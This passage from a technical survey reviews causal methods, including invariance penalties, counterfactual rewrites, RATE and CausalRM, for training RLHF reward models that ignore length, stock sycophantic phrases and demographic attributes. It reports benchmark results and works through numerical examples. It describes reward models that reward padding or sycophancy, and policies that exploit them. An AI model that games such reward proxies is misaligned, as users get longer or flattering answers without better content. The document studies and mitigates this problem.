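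Huang and colleagues' regression gives a fourth answer, a difference of only 0.96 between thorough and superficial responses. It subtracts the average score at each length, which is 1.2 for short responses and 3.6 for long ones. Because length predicts thoroughness in these data, this removes part of the value of being thorough. Huang and colleagues assume that quality does not vary with length, which is not true in this case.

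The papers disagree about which causal graph is right. Shinoda and colleagues treat the neurons that track style as mediators. Zheng and colleagues draw length as a mediator between the step and its score, but call it a "confounding factor". Song and colleagues draw step length as a confounder. Huang and colleagues use no graph, and neither do Fein and colleagues, who look for a direction they can remove.

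The disagreement arises partly because the graphs describe different stages. When people write and label training data, the topic or a request for detail can influence both the text and the rating, so confounding is plausible. By the time a frozen reward model scores a response, the text is finished and determines the length. The mediator graph fits this stage better because length cannot cause the text.

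The label matters less when a developer can set the feature inside the reward model. Song and colleagues' procedure computes r(x, z) for several fixed values of z and averages the results, which is the same as averaging controlled comparisons. If lengths 1 and 3 are equally common in the running example, the procedure scores A at (2.1 + 4.3)/2 = 3.2 and B at (3.4 + 6.2)/2 = 4.8. These are the scores A and B get when an intervention holds length at 2. A developer who has only a table of scores cannot intervene this way, so the answer depends on the choice of graph.

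An experiment can test whether length affects the score or only correlates with it. If a developer pads a response without adding any facts and the score rises, the reward model is responding to the padding. Zheng and colleagues found such effects with lengthened steps, and Fein and colleagues found them with padded answers. But these tests add redundant words, and a reward model may respond differently to the extra length that a fuller explanation needs.

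## Training a reward model to ignore a feature

Corrections to a frozen reward model are meant to undo an influence the model has already learned. A developer who can retrain the model may instead change the training so that the model never learns to use the unwanted feature. The usual goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would get the same score if that feature alone had been different.

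### What invariance demands

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the formal definition. Let X be a text and Z a feature that should not matter. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

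except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. For a reward model, X is a prompt with its response and f is the score. The definition applies to each response separately, so it is not enough for the scores to be equal on average.

One example from Veitch and colleagues is a model that reads a product review and predicts how many "helpful" votes it will get. The label Y is the number of votes, and the feature Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. They divide the text into three parts, according to how each relates to the feature and the label.

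| Part of the text | Does sentiment affect it? | Does it affect the votes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_Z^⊥ | No | It may | The topic |
| X_Y^⊥ | It may | No | The choice between "great" and "bad" |
| X_{Y∧Z} | Yes | Yes | Extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer |

An invariant predictor can use only X_Z^⊥, so it has to ignore the enthusiastic reviewer's extra detail, even though that detail makes the review more helpful.

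Nobody can check the definition directly, because nobody observes the same text with two different values of the feature Z. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that a developer can check in ordinary data. If the text causes the label, and Z and the label share a hidden common cause, the output of an invariant predictor must be statistically independent of Z. If the label causes the text, as when a critic's opinion of a film shapes the review, the output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer who assumes the wrong causal graph may fail to produce invariance or discard more information than necessary.

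### Penalising statistical dependence

Wang and colleagues turn these conditions into a penalty for reward models. They sort responses into bins by the unwanted feature, such as length, and penalise differences between bins in the model's output. Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for the function, within a chosen family, whose average differs most between two groups. To the usual loss on comparisons, they add

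λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of outputs in bin m, the sum covers all pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their text applies the penalty to the model's internal representation of the response, while their printed formula applies it to the reward. The representation is the stricter choice, because a score computed from it cannot depend on length if the representation does not.

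The penalty has two versions. The unconditional version compares all responses in different bins. The conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones, and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

A reward model can satisfy the unconditional condition without being invariant. Suppose half of the short responses and half of the long ones are thorough, and a model gives a score of 1 to short thorough responses and long superficial ones, and 0 to the rest. Half the responses at each length score 1, so the penalty is zero. Yet changing the length of any response without changing its thoroughness would change its score. Veitch and colleagues explain that the condition describes whole distributions, whereas invariance is about individual texts. A hidden common cause can also mask an effect. If padding adds a point, but the people who pad write answers worth a point less,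 long and short answers will get the same scores.

The penalty can also apply to a model that is already invariant to length. In the invented data set used earlier to compare mediators and confounders, half the responses were thorough, and 80% of the thorough responses were long, compared with 20% of the superficial ones. A model that scores thorough responses 1 and superficial ones 0 ignores length, but its average score is 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones, so the unconditional penalty pushes it to reward thoroughness less. The independence condition fails here because thoroughness causes length, and the graph Veitch and colleagues assume has no arrow for that effect.

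Wang and colleagues tested both versions of the penalty by training Llama-3 8B language models with the resulting rewards. For sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and of the rejected response 20% of the time. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%. The user's suggestion is the correct answer in their template, so the test measures how often the language model repeats a stock phrase, not whether it would contradict a user who was wrong.

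For length, both versions gave a better trade-off between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. This suggests less bias towards long answers, but a model invariant to length would not favour short ones either.

The discrimination test consisted of questions such as whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. Wang and colleagues measured how much these attributes influenced the decisions. The average influence was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional penalty. But in the questions that tested for implicit bias, the influence of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty.

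A further test shows how much the choice of version can matter. Wang and colleagues filtered sets of reviews so that every positive one mentioned a concept, such as food, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per data set. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the concept sways the model's answer.

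| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1, 13.9 | 97.7, 3.8 | 98.6, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9, 18.2 | 88.0, 11.7 | 57.6, 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0, 9.9 | 65.3, 2.3 | 82.4, 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias in all three data sets, and the conditional penalty reduced it more in each. But the conditional penalty also lowered accuracy by 16 points on IMDB and raised it by 15 on Amazon, so a developer should not choose between the two on bias alone. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for these accuracy changes to future work.

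### Constructing the missing comparisons

A penalty relies on patterns across many responses. Another approach trains the reward model on pairs of responses that differ in only one respect. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built such pairs to reduce length bias.

1. They sampled 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was the longer one.
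2. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in two ways. One kind of rewrite keeps the content and changes the length, by adding or cutting filler and repetition, to match the other response in the comparison. The other kind keeps the length roughly the same and makes the content worse, for example by removing or replacing details.
3. They set aside the original labels and scored everything with a reference reward model. If more than half of the changes in length reversed its preference between two responses, they classed the pair as length-biased. This was true of 47.4% of pairs.
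4. For the length-biased pairs, they trained on the comparisons that had reversed, using the new preference as the label. They also trained the model to prefer each original response to its degraded version of the same length. This gave 412,286 training pairs in total.

Step 3 uses rewriting to estimate a natural direct effect. In the running example, response A outscores response B but would score lower if rewritten at B's length, so the new pair teaches the model to choose B. No person confirms this label. If shortening A also removed its best point, the model learns to prefer B to a weaker version of A that was not in the original data.

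Kim and colleagues retrained an existing three-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model got right. The first row uses human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and includes only pairs in which people preferred the much shorter answer.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer preferred | 24.9 | 49.3 |
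| RewardBench, chat | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0 | 49.5 |

Kim and colleagues describe the new results as more balanced, with no loss of general performance. However, each test is a choice between two answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and the retrained model scores within three points of that in every row. These figures show that the model lost its preference for length, but they are little evidence that it learned to judge content instead.

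The language models trained with these rewards give stronger evidence. With the corrected reward model, the length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 18.97% to 37.18% and the raw win rate from 28.45% to 32.55%, while the average answer became 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone do not explain the improvement. ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, produced slightly shorter answers but won only 11.34% of comparisons. The corrected reward model therefore seems to carry some information about quality that the benchmark did not detect.

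Kim and colleagues had to decide in advance that length was the problem. CROME, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), does not require a list of unwanted features. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. This produces pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

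To teach the reward model what to ignore, CROME attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. An accurate account of photosynthesis and a muddled one are equally useless to someone who asked about mortgage rates. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, each tie adds

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the training loss, which is smallest when Δ = 0.

The running example suggests that training on ties removes only part of the effect of padding. An answer to the wrong question has no quality, so q = 0 and the score r = q + 0.8m + 0.3qm reduces to 0.8m. Training on ties pushes the 0.8 towards zero. The ties provide no signal for reducing the interaction 0.3qm, which is already zero for irrelevant answers, so padding could still raise the score of a relevant one. The subtraction in CoLD, the method for scoring steps in mathematics, also leaves this interaction in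 place.

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons between answers to different questions. These are average accuracies on RewardBench for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

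The gains over RRM were mostly in safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2-9B, safety accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%, while accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

The CROME paper also reports results on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of benchmark items but not their meaning. Among models that read both answers together and predict which is better, CROME was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unchanged benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Because these drops are similar, much of CROME's lead on the altered items reflects its higher accuracy on the unchanged ones. Both models remain sensitive to changes that should not matter.

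### When a rewrite changes something else

Constructed pairs isolate one attribute only if the rewriter changes nothing else. Srivastava and colleagues point out that changing an attribute that matters can also change one that doesn't, and vice versa. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and a paraphrase intended to change only the style may alter the facts. This is one reason they prefer ties on unrelated questions, which need no further rewriting. But their pairs with a clear winner still depend on rewriting, and their theoretical guarantee assumes that the attributes that matter do not affect the spurious ones.

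Kim and colleagues used a classifier to discard rewrites that had changed the wrong thing. It removed only about 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini rarely made mistakes or the classifier missed many. Their training pairs may also introduce a new shortcut, because the rewritten text loses every comparison between an original and its degraded version. A reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style and mark it down without assessing the content. CROME is less exposed to this because its rewritten answers win some comparisons and lose others.

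Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel some rewriting errors when measuring how a reward model responds to an attribute. They noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of fixing typos. They therefore rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites.

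Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y that gives the attribute the value w, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For a response that has the attribute, RATE computes

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

For a response that lacks it, RATE computes

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The estimated effect is the average of these differences. The original response appears in neither formula except as material for the rewriter.

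Reber and colleagues tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel affected its score, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, so comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so RATE, which compares the two rewrites, correctly estimates an effect of zero. Over the whole data set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

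Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if the effect of those changes on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else.

The running example shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose we want to know how much the score of a response of length 1 rises when its quality goes from 1 to 2. The true increase is 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3.

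| What the rewriter does to length | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces length 2 | 4.8 − 2.1 = 2.7 | 4.8 − 3.2 = 1.6 |
| Adds one unit each time | 4.8 − 2.1 = 2.7 | 4.8 − 4.3 = 0.5 |

If every rewrite has length 2, RATE removes most of the error, and the remaining 0.3 comes from the interaction between quality and length. If each rewrite is longer than the last, RATE compares texts of different lengths and underestimates the effect.

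Length is a difficult attribute for RATE because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. These accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they do not cancel, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length also includes the effect of the facts.

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that length had much smaller effects than a simple comparison of long and short responses implies. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That cannot be true of every reward model, since Fein and colleagues changed some models' choices just by padding an answer. Reber and colleagues used RATE to measure reward models, not to train one. A developer could adapt it for training by building pairs from first and second rewrites, so that both responses carry the rewriter's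 habits.

### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, avoid both rewriting and naming the unwanted features. Their method, CausalRM, takes the vector h with which a reward model represents a response and encodes it as two shorter vectors, a "causal" part z_c and a "non-causal" part z_nc. Several components then train together:

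- The reward head computes the score from z_c alone. A penalty limits how much information z_c can carry.
- An adversarial head tries to predict which response people preferred from z_nc alone. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the signal that this head sends back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the prediction harder.
- A reconstruction head rebuilds h from both parts, which discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.

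The comparison included GoalRM, which trains the representation to separate preferred from rejected responses, and InfoRM, which limits the information in the representation but does not split it. The first three rows give percent accuracy on benchmarks outside the training data.

| Measure | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, mathematics | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
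| Preferences, dialogue | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Final answers of the trained language model, mathematics | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |
| Points lost in the stock-phrase test | 11.4 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

For the last row, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each, so it no longer indicated which response was better. They also found that CausalRM's average score barely changed with the length of a mathematical solution, whereas the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores.

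The training objective puts whatever predicts people's choices into z_c and removes it from z_nc, but this does not guarantee that z_c contains causes of quality. If raters favour long answers, length predicts their choices, so the objective encourages the encoder to put length in z_c, whether or not length causes quality.

The stock phrase should have caused this problem because it strongly predicted the training labels, but CausalRM mostly ignored it. The limit on information may explain much of this, since InfoRM, which has such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. The tests for length and the stock phrase are good evidence about those two features. For any other feature, a developer would have to name it and run another test, which is the work the method was meant to avoid.

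### When extra length is an explanation

Whether a reward model should be invariant to length depends on what "length" means. If Z is the amount of padding, an invariant model loses nothing of value. If Z is the amount of space the writer had, X(z) contains more explanation when z is larger, and an invariant model cannot reward the extra explanation.

Fairness researchers met the same difficulty. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a prediction about a person would be the same if their sex or race had been different. Veitch and colleagues note that this is counterfactual invariance with a protected attribute as Z. But some diseases are more common in one sex, so a diagnostic model that removed every influence of sex would lose medically useful information. Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific counterfactual fairness, from 2018, removes only the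 influence along unfair paths.

A developer can sometimes impose such a requirement without computing any counterfactuals. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, in causal models without confounding, a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness can be checked on ordinary data by testing whether admission is independent of sex among applicants to the same department. Sex may still influence which department a person applies to. For a reward model, the amount of explanation could take the place of the department.

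Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, use a similar idea for medical images. Let S be the patient's sex, Y the true diagnosis and X the image. Sex can affect the image by making a disease more or less likely, which is the path they want to keep, or in ways unrelated to the disease, which is the path they want to block. Estimating the counterfactual probabilities would require a model of the distribution of whole images. Tian and colleagues replace this with the constraint

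I(S; X | Y) = 0,

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that S reveals about X once Y is known. They prove that meeting the constraint is enough to remove the direct effect of sex on the prediction, in a causal graph that leaves out hidden common causes.

Training two networks against each other approximates the constraint. One alters each image, and the other tries to guess the patient's sex from the altered image and the diagnosis. The first succeeds when the second guesses no better than it could from the diagnosis alone. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, prediction accuracy fell only from 85.87% to 85.80%, while the information that predictions carried about sex, given the diagnosis, fell from 0.0112 to 0.0012. On another set, MIMIC-CXR, that information fell from 0.0106 to 0.0023, and accuracy dropped by 1.2 points.

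These information figures measure how far the predictions depart from equalized odds, the condition that predictions are independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis. The constraint implies equalized odds, so a high figure would mean that the method had failed. A low figure does not prove that the method worked, because predictions can satisfy equalized odds and still violate the constraint. Tian and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could calculate the direct effect itself.

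For a reward model, S would be length, Y the quality of the response and X the model's representation of the response. The representation could differ between long and short responses only as far as their quality differed. If thoroughness is the measure of quality in the data set where most thorough responses are long, a model that scores only thoroughness meets this constraint, because it gives every thorough response 1 and every superficial one 0, whatever their length. The same model would have incurred the unconditional penalty. A model that rewards padding would violate the constraint, since it would score longer responses higher than shorter ones of equal quality.

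Wang and colleagues' conditional penalty already has this form, with the rater's choice in place of true quality. It is the only one of these reward-model methods with such a constraint. They introduce it because developers mainly care whether a language model can produce the kind of response that people chose, and they do not present it as path-specific.

The substitution matters because a rater's choice can depend on length. If raters always picked the longer response, and a reward model reproduced their choices by giving every chosen response one score and every rejected response another, the score would be independent of length within each group. The conditional penalty on the score would then be zero, and the model would still treat length as quality. In mathematics, a developer can avoid this by using checked answers as Y. For a summary or a piece of advice, the developer would need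 a measure of quality free of length bias, and a developer who had one for every response would not need to train a reward model.
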